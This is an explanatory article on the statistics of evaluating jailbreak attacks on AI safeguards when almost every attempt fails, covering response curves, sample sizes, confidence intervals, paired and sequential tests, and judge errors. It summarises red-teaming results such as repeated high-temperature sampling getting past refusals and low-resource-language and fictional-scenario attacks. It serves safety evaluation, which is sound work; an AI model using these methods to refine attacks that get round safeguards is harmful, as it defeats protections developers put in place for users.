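# Measuring small improvements in attacks on AI safeguards when almost every attempt fails

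## What is an improvement in an attack, and how can a yes-or-no outcome hide it?

A safeguard is a mechanism meant to stop an AI system from producing output that its developer has prohibited. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and some add separate programs that screen the requests or the replies. An evaluator tests a safeguard by attacking it, which means altering a request that the system should refuse, or the conditions under which the system receives it, to try to get an answer anyway. Attacks on language models are commonly called "jailbreaks". The evaluator tries the attack on a set of test cases, each with one goal or input, and a judge (a person or a program) decides whether each attempt succeeded. In most evaluations, the judge returns only a yes or a no.

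Suppose the evaluator makes a small change to the attack, called a modification, and wants to know whether it helped. A few dozen attempts with each version may be enough to tell if the safeguard is weak. But against a strong safeguard, both versions fail almost every time, so their records look the same whether or not the modification had any effect.

### Why small gains matter

Evaluators can judge a defence only by how particular attacks fare against it, so a weak defence looks strong if it has faced only weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

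Evaluators usually develop a strong attack by trying variants and keeping the ones that seem to work better, which helps only if they can tell better from worse. The clearest evidence that this can fail comes from a neighbouring field. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that improve AI agents by repeatedly rewriting their instructions and keeping whichever version scores higher. It defines an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement the evaluation can reliably distinguish from noise. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, it found that some candidate instructions did help, but comparing two candidates on one run each picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The conditions were also fairly easy, since in a related test on the same benchmark, an agent with a randomly drawn candidate completed between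 40% and 49% of its attempts, depending on the time allowed. An attack that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gives the evaluator far fewer successes to compare.

### The observed rate and the quantity behind it

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because published rates generally give the fraction of goals met, not the fraction of attempts that succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) writes out the common version, in which a goal counts as met if the judge passes at least one of up to K responses, and the rate is the number of goals met divided by the total number of goals, n. The two fractions are equal when there is one response per goal but can differ widely when there are many, so a success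 rate means little without the procedure that produced it.

Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the observed success rate from the quantity it estimates, which they call the attack success probability. If one attack succeeds on 65% of goals and another on 40%, those rates describe only the attempts made. Concluding that the first attack is better requires inferring from the rates that its success probability is also higher.

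An improvement in an attack is a change that raises its underlying probability of success. The observed success rate can rise without an improvement or stay the same after one. This difference between the underlying probability and the observed rate is hard to ignore when both are near zero. For example, an attack that fails in all 100 of 100 independent attempts has an observed rate of zero. If its true chance of success were one in 1,000 per attempt, it would still produce that result 90% of the time, and if the chance were one in 200, it would do so 61% of the time.

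### Attack strength and the response curve

An attack has no single success probability, since some test cases are harder than others. It would help to separate what belongs to the attack from what belongs to the case. Psychometricians met the same problem with examinations, where a student's mark depends on both the student and the questions, and their answer is item response theory, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) credits to work by Lord, Novick and Birnbaum in 1968. Put the attack in the place of the student and the test case in the place of the question, and the standard formula reads:

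P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − b)))

P is the chance that an attempt on this test case succeeds, and exp is the exponential function. Attack strength, s, is an unobserved quantity that raises the chance of success on every case as it grows. It has no natural unit or zero point, so only differences in strength are meaningful. The difficulty of the case, b, is the strength at which the attack succeeds half the time. The steepness, a, describes how sharply the chance rises around that point, and so how well the case separates two attacks of nearly equal strength. Plotting P against s gives an S-shaped response curve that is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle.

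The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal exp(a(s − b)), so a given gain in strength multiplies the odds by the same factor on every case with the same steepness a, however hard the case is. When a = 1, a modification that raises strength by about 0.69 doubles the odds.

| | Hard case | Middling case |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty minus original strength | 6.9 | 0 |
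| Odds of success, before and after | 1 to 999, then 2 to 999 | 1 to 1, then 2 to 1 |
| Chance of success, before and after | 0.1%, then 0.2% | 50%, then 67% |
| Expected successes in 100 attempts | 0.1, then 0.2 | 50, then 67 |

The modification is equally good in both columns. If the evaluator makes 100 independent attempts with each version, the modified attack succeeds more often in about 99% of such comparisons on the middling case. On the hard case, it succeeds more often in about 17% of comparisons and less often in about 8%. The remaining three quarters are ties, nearly always with no successes for either version. An evaluator who keeps only modifications that visibly help would usually discard this one after testing it on the hard case.

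The steepness, a, also affects how easily a gain can be detected. With a = 2 and the same strengths and difficulties, the same gain would multiply the odds of success by four. In the middling case, the success rate would rise from 50% to 80%, making the gain even easier to detect. In the hard case, it would rise from about one in a million to about four in a million, so a hundred attempts would reveal even less than they did with a = 1.

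### How far to trust the curve

There is some evidence that attack success follows a curve of roughly this shape. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target language models. For each target, they fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success against the gap between the two models' scores on a general benchmark. A straight line in log-odds is an S-curve in probability, and they report that it predicts success well for most current targets. However, the data are coarse for studying small improvements. Each success rate covers 50 test cases and is the best result from several attacks, and a case counts as a success if any of up to 25 tries succeeded. The fit supports the general shape across attackers of very different ability, but it does not show that a small modification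 to an attack moves every case along the same curve.

At the bottom of the curve, where the chance of success is tiny, the chance nearly equals the odds, so each equal step in strength multiplies it by about the same factor. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) gives the corresponding result for computing power. Where the log-odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of the attacker's compute, a very small success rate grows as a power of that compute. An attack's success rate can therefore grow many times over and still be too close to zero for anyone to notice.

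The model assumes that outcomes on different test cases are independent once strength is fixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to reasoning problems, notes that this assumption fails when items share some further factor, because success on one then still carries information about another. Test cases on the same subject could easily share such a factor.

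In the model, an attack also has a single strength, which implies that a modification helps on every case or on none. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a more general problem using two performance curves, one before an improvement and one after, that differ only within a band of difficulty. If no test case falls inside that band, the chance of success doesn't change on any case tested, and repeating the tests won't reveal the gain. A modification that helps on some cases and hurts on others has no single gain in strength. The model's curve is best treated as a simplification that explains why small gains disappear but may not hold for a particular attack.

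### The floor effect

Psychologists and educational testers call it a floor effect when a test is so hard that everyone scores at or near zero, which hides real differences between the candidates, as in the hard case in the table. The opposite, a ceiling effect, appears in safety benchmarks that most models pass. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the same response curve to six benchmarks, but there the unobserved strength belongs to the model under test, and a success is a safe response. On a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their fitted strengths ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Scores as close as 0.957 and 0.999 can correspond to strengths almost five units apart.

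This is encouraging, up to a point. On 1,000 items, those two scores amount to 43 unsafe responses and 1, so the curve was fitted to real differences, even if the estimates at the very top rest on a handful of responses. An evaluator whose attacks have all failed has no such differences to fit. The log-odds of an observed rate of zero are minus infinity, so changing the scale cannot separate two attacks with no recorded successes.

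### Defences that answer at random and defences that do not

The worked example assumed that each new attempt on the same test case is an independent draw, which is true only for some defences. If a defence lets each attempt through independently with a fixed probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where this chance reaches about 60% over 90 attempts although the attack has not improved. If instead the defence always gives the same answer to the same input, the chance of success for that input is either 0 or 1, so attempts after the first add nothing.

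*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares random and deterministic defences on image classifiers. One defence in the study adds random noise to copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the classifications; its deterministic version uses the same noise every time. As an attacker resubmitted the same images, the deterministic version's accuracy stayed flat, while the random version's fell below it. Randomness had also misled earlier researchers, who credited it with making classifiers robust because it disrupted the standard attacks of the time. Later work overcame those defences.

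When an evaluator compares two attacks, the meaning of P depends on whether the defence is random or deterministic. If it is random, P can be the chance of success over repeated attempts on one input. For a deterministic defence, P has to be a proportion across inputs, such as the share of test cases of a given difficulty on which the attack works, so the evaluator needs more inputs to get more information. After a hundred failures on a single input, the evaluator cannot tell from the results alone whether the defence is random and occasionally fails or is deterministic and always refuses that input.

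Language models fall somewhere between the two. They normally choose each piece of text at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The verdict changed at least once on 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. The judge used three categories, so some of those changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next piece and should repeat itself, 5% to 12% of verdicts changed between seeds, partly because the judge was inconsistent. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) traces some of this variation to how the hardware groups requests, which changes the order of the arithmetic. Only 12% to 58% of supposedly deterministic responses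 were identical, though the verdict flipped on no more than 4.3% of the cells measured.

A developer can also make a system more deterministic. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses at a temperature of 2.0 to each of a set of requests that seven models refuse at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests drew at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Their method first checks whether the deterministic answer would be a refusal and, if so, returns that answer. This raised the share of refusals preserved in a single response from 91.9% to 98.3%. Repeating an attempt against such a system would yield much less than repeating it against the same model without the check.

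When a model's responses vary randomly, a measured success rate of zero can hide many requests that would sometimes succeed. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to the model Llama 2. Under their strictest definition of success, a single response to each request produced no successes. With 100 responses to each, half of the requests produced at least one success, or about 42% according to an informal reading by hand. The exact numbers are uncertain because nobody had independently validated the judge in this setting, and 100 responses give it 100 chances to make a mistake. Still, the single-response test could not have distinguished this model from one whose safeguards never fail.

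When almost every attempt fails, an evaluator can measure small improvements in three ways. The first is to choose test cases whose difficulty is close to the attack's strength, where a small gain makes a visible difference. The second is to measure progress on a proxy target, an easier or graded substitute for the real one. Both depend on the gain carrying over to the real target. The third is to estimate the very small success rate on the real target directly, which avoids that question but needs methods more efficient than plain repetition.

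## How many attempts does it take to tell two attacks apart?

The obvious way to compare two attacks is to try each one many times and see which succeeds more often. An evaluator can calculate in advance how many attempts this will take, so repetition is also a useful baseline for judging more sophisticated methods. The calculation is simplest when every attempt is independent and has the same success probability, p. Attempts on real systems often violate that assumption, and the comparison can then require many more attempts.

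### The error in a small success rate

If an evaluator makes n attempts, the observed success rate will differ from p by chance. The usual measure of how far it tends to stray is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 1,000 attempts, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points when p is 50% and 0.1 points when p is 0.1%. In the second case, the error is as large as the rate itself. The relative error, which is the standard error divided by p, is therefore more useful for small rates. It equals √((1 − p) / (np)), or roughly 1/√(np) when p is small.

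Since np is the expected number of successes, the precision of a small rate depends on how many successes the evaluator sees. Estimating a small rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 successes. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts therefore needs about 100,000 attempts, while an attack that works half the time needs only 100 for the same relative error.

### When every attempt fails

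A run of failures still puts an upper limit on p, the success probability. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest success probability that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time. The answer is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

When all n attempts fail, the rule of three gives 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success probability, provided n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations. After 100 attempts without a success, the success probability could still be as high as about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 failures to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

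The rule of three is a poor way to compare attacks. If one attack fails in all 100 attempts and another fails in all 1,000, their upper limits are 3% and 0.3%, but only because the evaluator tried the second one more often. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* says that each limit is pessimistic, so combining several gives a result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies.

### The cost of a comparison

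To plan a comparison, the evaluator chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, conventionally 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, conventionally 80%. For two success probabilities p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives this approximation for the number of attempts needed with each attack:

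n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.960 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

Suppose the original attack succeeds 0.1% of the time and the modified one 0.2%. The first term in the square brackets is about 0.107 and the second about 0.046. The square of their sum is about 0.0235. Dividing that by the squared difference between the success rates, 0.000001, gives about 23,500 attempts per attack, or 47,000 in total.

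Detecting the same change in attack strength would take only about 137 attempts per attack on a test case where the change raises the success rate from 50% to 67%. A hundred attempts were enough to put the modified attack ahead 99% of the time, but a significant result requires a larger lead. The hard case therefore takes about 170 times as many attempts.

When both success rates are small and the modification multiplies the original rate p by a factor r, the formula simplifies to approximately 7.85(1 + r) / ((r − 1)²p) attempts per attack. If both rates were ten times lower, the comparison would need about ten times as many attempts, but the expected number of successes for each attack would stay about the same.

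| Original and modified rates | Attempts per attack | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 0.1% and 0.15% | 78,400 | 78 and 118 |
| 0.1% and 0.11% | 1.65 million | 1,650 and 1,810 |

The last two rows are more worrying for an evaluator who improves an attack in small steps. Doubling the success rate is a large gain for a small modification, and detecting an increase of a tenth takes 70 times as many attempts as detecting a doubling. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* states the usual rule that halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample. When the success rate is near zero, the required sample grows slightly less than this, because the modified attack's results also vary less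 when the gain is smaller.

Plain repetition becomes impractical when successes are very rare. At an original rate of one in 100,000, detecting a doubling would take over two million attempts per attack. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, treat plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and study alternatives.

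A rougher calculation helps explain these numbers. Suppose the evaluator tries both attacks equally often and only the modified one ever succeeds. If the attacks were equally effective, each success would be as likely to come from one as from the other, so the chance of all k successes coming from the same attack would be 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. This is about 6% for five successes and about 3% for six, so the evaluator needs at least six successes to none for significance at the 5% level. At a success rate of 0.2%, the modified attack would take 3,000 attempts on average to succeed six times, and in the same number of attempts the original would normally have succeeded about three times.

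### Error bars near zero

Many evaluators report an interval around each success rate, and the choice of interval matters a great deal when almost every attempt fails. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the theorem to compute standard errors for language-model evaluations, and notes that error bars were still largely missing from traditional question-and-answer tests.

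Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to using this method on small datasets. If every attempt fails, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the evaluator were certain that the attack could never work. With only a few successes, such as one to three in 1,000 attempts, the lower end of the interval falls below zero, which is impossible for a probability.

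| 95% interval | No successes in 1,000 | One success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.38% | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0 to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.003% to 0.37% | 0.02% to 0.56% |

The upper limits for zero successes are slightly above the rule of three's 0.3% because these intervals are two-sided and allow only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

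A larger sample does not reliably fix the normal approximation. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often its nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 attempts, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage can jump like this because the number of successes must be a whole number. With 591 attempts, the interval for exactly one success reaches just above 0.5%. With 592, it ends just below, so samples with one success, which occur about 15% of the time at that rate, start to produce intervals that exclude the true rate.

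The interval is less reliable at the low success rates that matter here. When the true rate is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts produce no successes about 37% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall in simulations with 100 test questions, where the interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. But they drew the true success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, so few were close to zero.

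Wilson's 1927 interval avoids the collapse by calculating a separate standard error for each possible value of p, assuming that value is true. It keeps every value within 1.96 such standard errors of the observed rate. With no successes in n attempts, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84). The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. It keeps every value of p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction.

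Brown and colleagues show that when the true success rate is about 0.18/n, where n is the number of attempts, Wilson's nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time, however large n is. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains it at least 95% of the time, but often far more than that. They call this method "wastefully conservative" unless a user insists on the 95% guarantee. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all success probabilities as equally likely.

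The Bayesian method can also give a direct probability that one attack is better than the other, but it is easy to read too much into that number. Suppose the modified attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the original never does. With uniform priors, the probability that the modified attack is better is about 75%. The calculation treats the two success probabilities as unrelated before the test. An evaluator who has made a small change to an existing attack would normally expect them to be close, and so should be less confident that the change helped.

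### Testing both attacks on the same cases

Running both attacks on the same test cases, rather than different ones, usually makes the comparison more precise, because a hard case lowers both success rates and its effect cancels out in the difference between them. Bowyer and colleagues note that this depends on the two sets of results being positively correlated, and that a negative correlation can make the comparison less precise.

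McNemar's test is the standard method for paired yes-or-no results. *TRIAGE*, a work on assessing clinical AI models, describes it as especially relevant to two classifiers evaluated on the same dataset. The test sorts cases by whether both attacks succeed, both fail, or only one succeeds. It ignores the first two groups because they don't show which attack is better.

Let b be the number of cases on which only the modified attack succeeds, and c the number on which only the original does. If the attacks are equally good, each of these b + c cases is equally likely to favour either attack. The exact version of the test therefore compares b with the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. With larger counts, the evaluator can calculate (b − c)²/(b + c) and declare a difference at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

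When success rates are very low, both attacks fail on almost every case. With success rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, exactly one of the attacks will succeed on between one and three cases in 1,000 on average, depending on how often they succeed on the same case. By the same arithmetic as before, a significant result requires at least six such cases, and six are enough only if they all favour the same attack.

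Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a version called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It is less conservative than the exact test and lowers the minimum from six cases to five.

Pairing can still greatly reduce the number of attempts needed if the modification never fails on a case where the original attack succeeds. In this most favourable situation, every case where the two attacks' results differ favours the modification, and on average one case in 1,000 does. The evaluator needs about 7,900 test cases for an 80% chance of seeing at least six such differences, compared with 23,500 attempts per attack without pairing. If successes are instead independent and all cases are equally hard, pairing doesn't reduce the number. The evaluator cannot know beforehand which situation applies,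 and few test sets contain thousands of distinct cases.

### Repeated attempts are not always new evidence

Repeating each case does not increase the effective sample size when the defence is deterministic. An evaluator who runs 50 inputs 470 times each will have 23,500 results per attack but only 50 independent observations. Using 23,500 as the sample size would make the standard error look more than 20 times smaller than it is.

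If a language model's results on the same input have a correlation of ρ, then K attempts on each of m inputs give about as much information as mK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent attempts. For example, with an invented ρ of 0.1, 100 attempts on each of 235 inputs are equivalent to about 2,200 independent attempts, less than a tenth of the 23,500 made. This reduction applies when the evaluator wants to estimate how well the attack works on inputs in general. If only those 235 inputs matter, repeated attempts do improve the estimate, provided the defence's responses are random.

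The clustered standard error, a common correction for grouped results, adds the correlations within each group to the ordinary formula. Bowyer and colleagues found that it still gave intervals that were too narrow with little data, and that only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage across sample sizes. The correction also fails completely when there are no successes, because it is calculated from how far each result is from the average, and those differences are all zero when every attempt fails.

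### False winners among many candidates

Evaluators rarely test just one modification. Suppose they test 100, making 1,000 attempts with each, and none has any effect, so the true success rate stays at 0.1%. Each modification will produce one success on average. The chance that a particular one produces four or more is only 1.9%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − 0.981¹⁰⁰, or about 85%. There is also about a 30% chance that at least one produces five or more. An evaluator who looks only at the best modification will therefore usually see a success rate at least four times the true one.

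A real improvement can get lost among these false ones. If one of the 100 candidates doubles the success rate to 0.2%, it has about a 14% chance of reaching four successes. On average, almost two of the 99 useless candidates will also reach four, so a candidate that reaches four is the real improvement only about 7% of the time.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 100 candidates, the level drops from 5% to 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false winner below 5%. To keep the same power to detect a doubling, each candidate then needs about 56,000 attempts instead of 23,500, or 5.6 million for all 100.

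### Retests, sequential tests and racing

A fresh retest requires fewer attempts. The evaluator uses the first round only to choose a candidate, then discards its results and compares the candidate with the original attack in new attempts, so luck in the first round cannot carry over to the second. Retesting a single candidate at the usual standard takes 23,500 attempts for each attack, in addition to the 100,000 in the first round.

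However, a retest cannot recover an improvement that the first round missed. In the example, the real improvement has about a 14% chance of reaching four successes, so with a retest at 80% power, the overall chance of finding it is about 11%. Lowering the threshold to two successes raises the overall chance to about 48%, but around 26 useless candidates would also pass. Retesting them would take over 600,000 attempts and, at a 5% significance level, produce about 0.65 false winners on average, so the evaluator would again need to correct for multiple comparisons.

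Sequential tests also save attempts, by letting the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result is not valid, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, sets stopping limits that account for continuous checking.

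Suppose the evaluator alternates between the attacks and wants to distinguish no gain from a doubled success rate. Each success then has a one-half chance of coming from the modified attack if there is no gain, and a two-thirds chance if the rate has doubled. The test adds ln(4/3), about 0.29, to a running score for each success of the modified attack and subtracts about 0.41 for each success of the original. If the evaluator tolerates a 2.5% chance of accepting a useless modification and a 20% chance of missing a real doubling, they accept the modification when the score reaches 3.47 and reject it at −1.58. Starting from zero, 13 successes in a row for the modified attack would lead to acceptance, and four in a row for the original would lead to rejection.

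By Wald's approximation, which slightly underestimates the number of attempts, this test needs about 12,400 per attack on average if both rates are 0.1%, and about 14,500 if the modification doubles the rate. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the 23,500 in the fixed plan. However, the evaluator must choose in advance what size of gain to look for, and cannot predict how many attempts a test will take. A test can need more than 23,500, particularly if the true gain is between zero and a doubling.

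Racing methods apply the same idea to many candidates at once. They test every candidate a little, drop those that are clearly behind, and use the remaining attempts on those that are still close. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for ranking language models. It stops testing a model once it can confidently separate that model from its neighbours in the ranking, and can report a tie if two models are still too close when the budget runs out. Across five benchmarks, the method used about 2% of the full evaluation budget, and 99% of its confident orderings were correct.

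That result probably does not transfer to attacks that nearly always fail. Balkır and colleagues ranked four models at a time, using graded scores and test items matched in difficulty to each model. The 2% also leaves out the initial work of measuring how difficult the items are, so the method saves work overall only after about 70 model evaluations.

When success rates are near zero, a race can drop few candidates early. By the rule of three, the evaluator needs 1,500 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 0.2%. A useless candidate with a true rate of 0.1% has only about a 22% chance of failing that many times in a row. After 1,500 attempts on each of 100 such candidates, or 150,000 in total, about 78 would still be in the race.

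## What besides chance makes two success rates differ?

More attempts reduce the sampling error in a success rate, but they cannot correct a difference in how the evaluator measured the two rates. Suppose one attack had more tries at each goal, or the judge was more likely to mistake its failures for successes. With enough attempts, the gap between the rates would be statistically significant even if neither attack was better.

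Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a sound comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its intended quantity (measurement validity). They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that is not a reason to prefer the new treatment, however many patients took part.

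They recommend stating the quantity in advance with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criterion defines which responses would count as successes if the judge never made a mistake. The goal distribution is the population of goals the test cases are meant to represent. The conditions cover everything else that governs the attack, such as the attacker's information and resources. The evaluator must also say how several attempts on one goal combine into a single result.

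Published rates often differ in these respects without any disclosure. Some are measured on the goals that the attacker used to develop the attack, and others on new goals. The label "Top-1" also has at least two meanings. In one study, it is the share of goals on which any variant of the attack worked. In another, it is the success rate of the best variant across all goals. When both are calculated from the same results, the second figure cannot be higher than the first and is often much lower.

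### Unequal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a method that varies a model's temperature and other decoding settings, and 0.31 for an optimisation-based attack. But the first method drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second had one response per goal. In the earlier example of a 1% chance per attempt, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

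To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, they tested two Llama 2 models on the same 100 goals, drawing 49 responses to each goal under each of the 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many goals, but on others they raised the chance of success from almost zero to a small one.

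The effect of extra attempts on the success rate depends on how the chance of success varies between goals. Suppose attempts always succeed on two goals out of ten and never succeed on the other eight. The success rate is 20%, whether the evaluator makes one attempt per goal or 49. Now suppose each attempt has a 92% chance of success on the first two goals and a 2% chance on the other eight. A single attempt per goal still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but with 49 attempts per goal, the evaluator can expect at least one success on about 70% of goals.

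Repetition alone can therefore look like a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 goals from a large comparison of 17 attack methods and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response was judged successful for 83% of the goals. The best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new attack should at least beat the unaltered request given the same number of tries.

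The 83% may also reflect the choice of goals. Many of the 160 requests were fairly innocuous, such as a question about how paid subscriptions work on adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate the developer's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. An attack that gets answers to such requests has not necessarily defeated a safeguard.

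The number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models with publicly available weights (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests. On Vicuna, an attack based on rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and one based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 32%. However, the rewriting attack had five separate searches of up to five rounds each per request, while the fictional attack had one response. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack to a single search and gave the fictional attack five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional attack rose to 66%.

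Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically significant. Both gaps are larger than sampling error would normally produce with 50 independent requests, but they ran each procedure only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs of the whole search. They also changed the number of searches and the number of responses together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Even the revised limits did not equalise compute, because rewriting makes additional calls to the model.

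### A different judge

The same study compared three judges. The first counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed written instructions to score whether a response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

| Attack category | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Written instructions |
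|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 144 of 150 (96.0%) | 94 of 150 (62.7%) | 4 of 150 (2.7%) |
| Fictional scenarios | 99 of 150 (66.0%) | 0 of 150 | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |

Attacks using low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text, ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase but doesn't answer the request.

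The fictional attack's results show that the classifier is not simply more lenient than the written instructions, so no fixed adjustment would convert one judge's rates into another's. The third judge has not been independently validated, and it may have favoured two of the eight attacks because they used the same model as the judge, Qwen3-30B, to prepare prompts or guide the search.

### Judge errors when successes are rare

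The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on two rates. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge passes. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. If the true success probability is p, the expected recorded rate is:

recorded rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected recorded rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. Equal accuracy on two systems therefore does not show that a judge compares them fairly.

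False positives matter more as real successes become rarer. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test in which most reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching judges catch about 90% of real successes and wrongly count about 30% of failures as successes. If 5% of attempts really succeed, about six of every seven recorded successes are false.

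At a true rate of 0.1%, even a much better judge has this problem. Suppose it catches every real success and mistakes only 1% of failures for successes. In 1,000 attempts, it will record, on average, one real success and about ten false ones. The table gives the expected results for 100,000 attempts with each attack.

| | Real successes | False successes | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, FPR 1% | 100 | 999 | 1.10% |
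| Modification that doubles the true rate, FPR 1% | 200 | 998 | 1.20% |
| Useless modification, FPR 1.2% | 100 | 1,199 | 1.30% |

The modification in the second row doubles the true success rate, but the recorded rate rises by only about 9%. Detecting that rise would take about 182,000 attempts per attack, by the earlier formula for comparing two rates. With a perfect judge, detecting the doubling would take 23,500.

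The useless modification is a more serious problem. It changes the style of the responses just enough for the judge to pass 1.2% of failures instead of 1%, so its recorded success rate rises twice as much as the real improvement's. With 182,000 attempts per attack, the evaluator would almost certainly conclude that this modification is better than the original, and more attempts would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

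Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if one passing response is enough for a goal to count as met, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count about 39.5% of goals as met after 50 responses each, even if every response failed. This assumes that the judge's errors are independent. A judge that always makes the same mistake on similar responses would produce fewer false successes, but they would be concentrated on particular goals.

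### What human checking can repair

An evaluator can remove most false successes by having people read every response that the judge passed. This takes fairly little work when successes are rare. In the example, 23,500 attempts with each attack would produce about 540 recorded successes in total. If the readers made no mistakes and the judge had missed no successes, the comparison would have as much power as it would with a perfect judge, without needing the roughly 158,000 additional attempts per attack.

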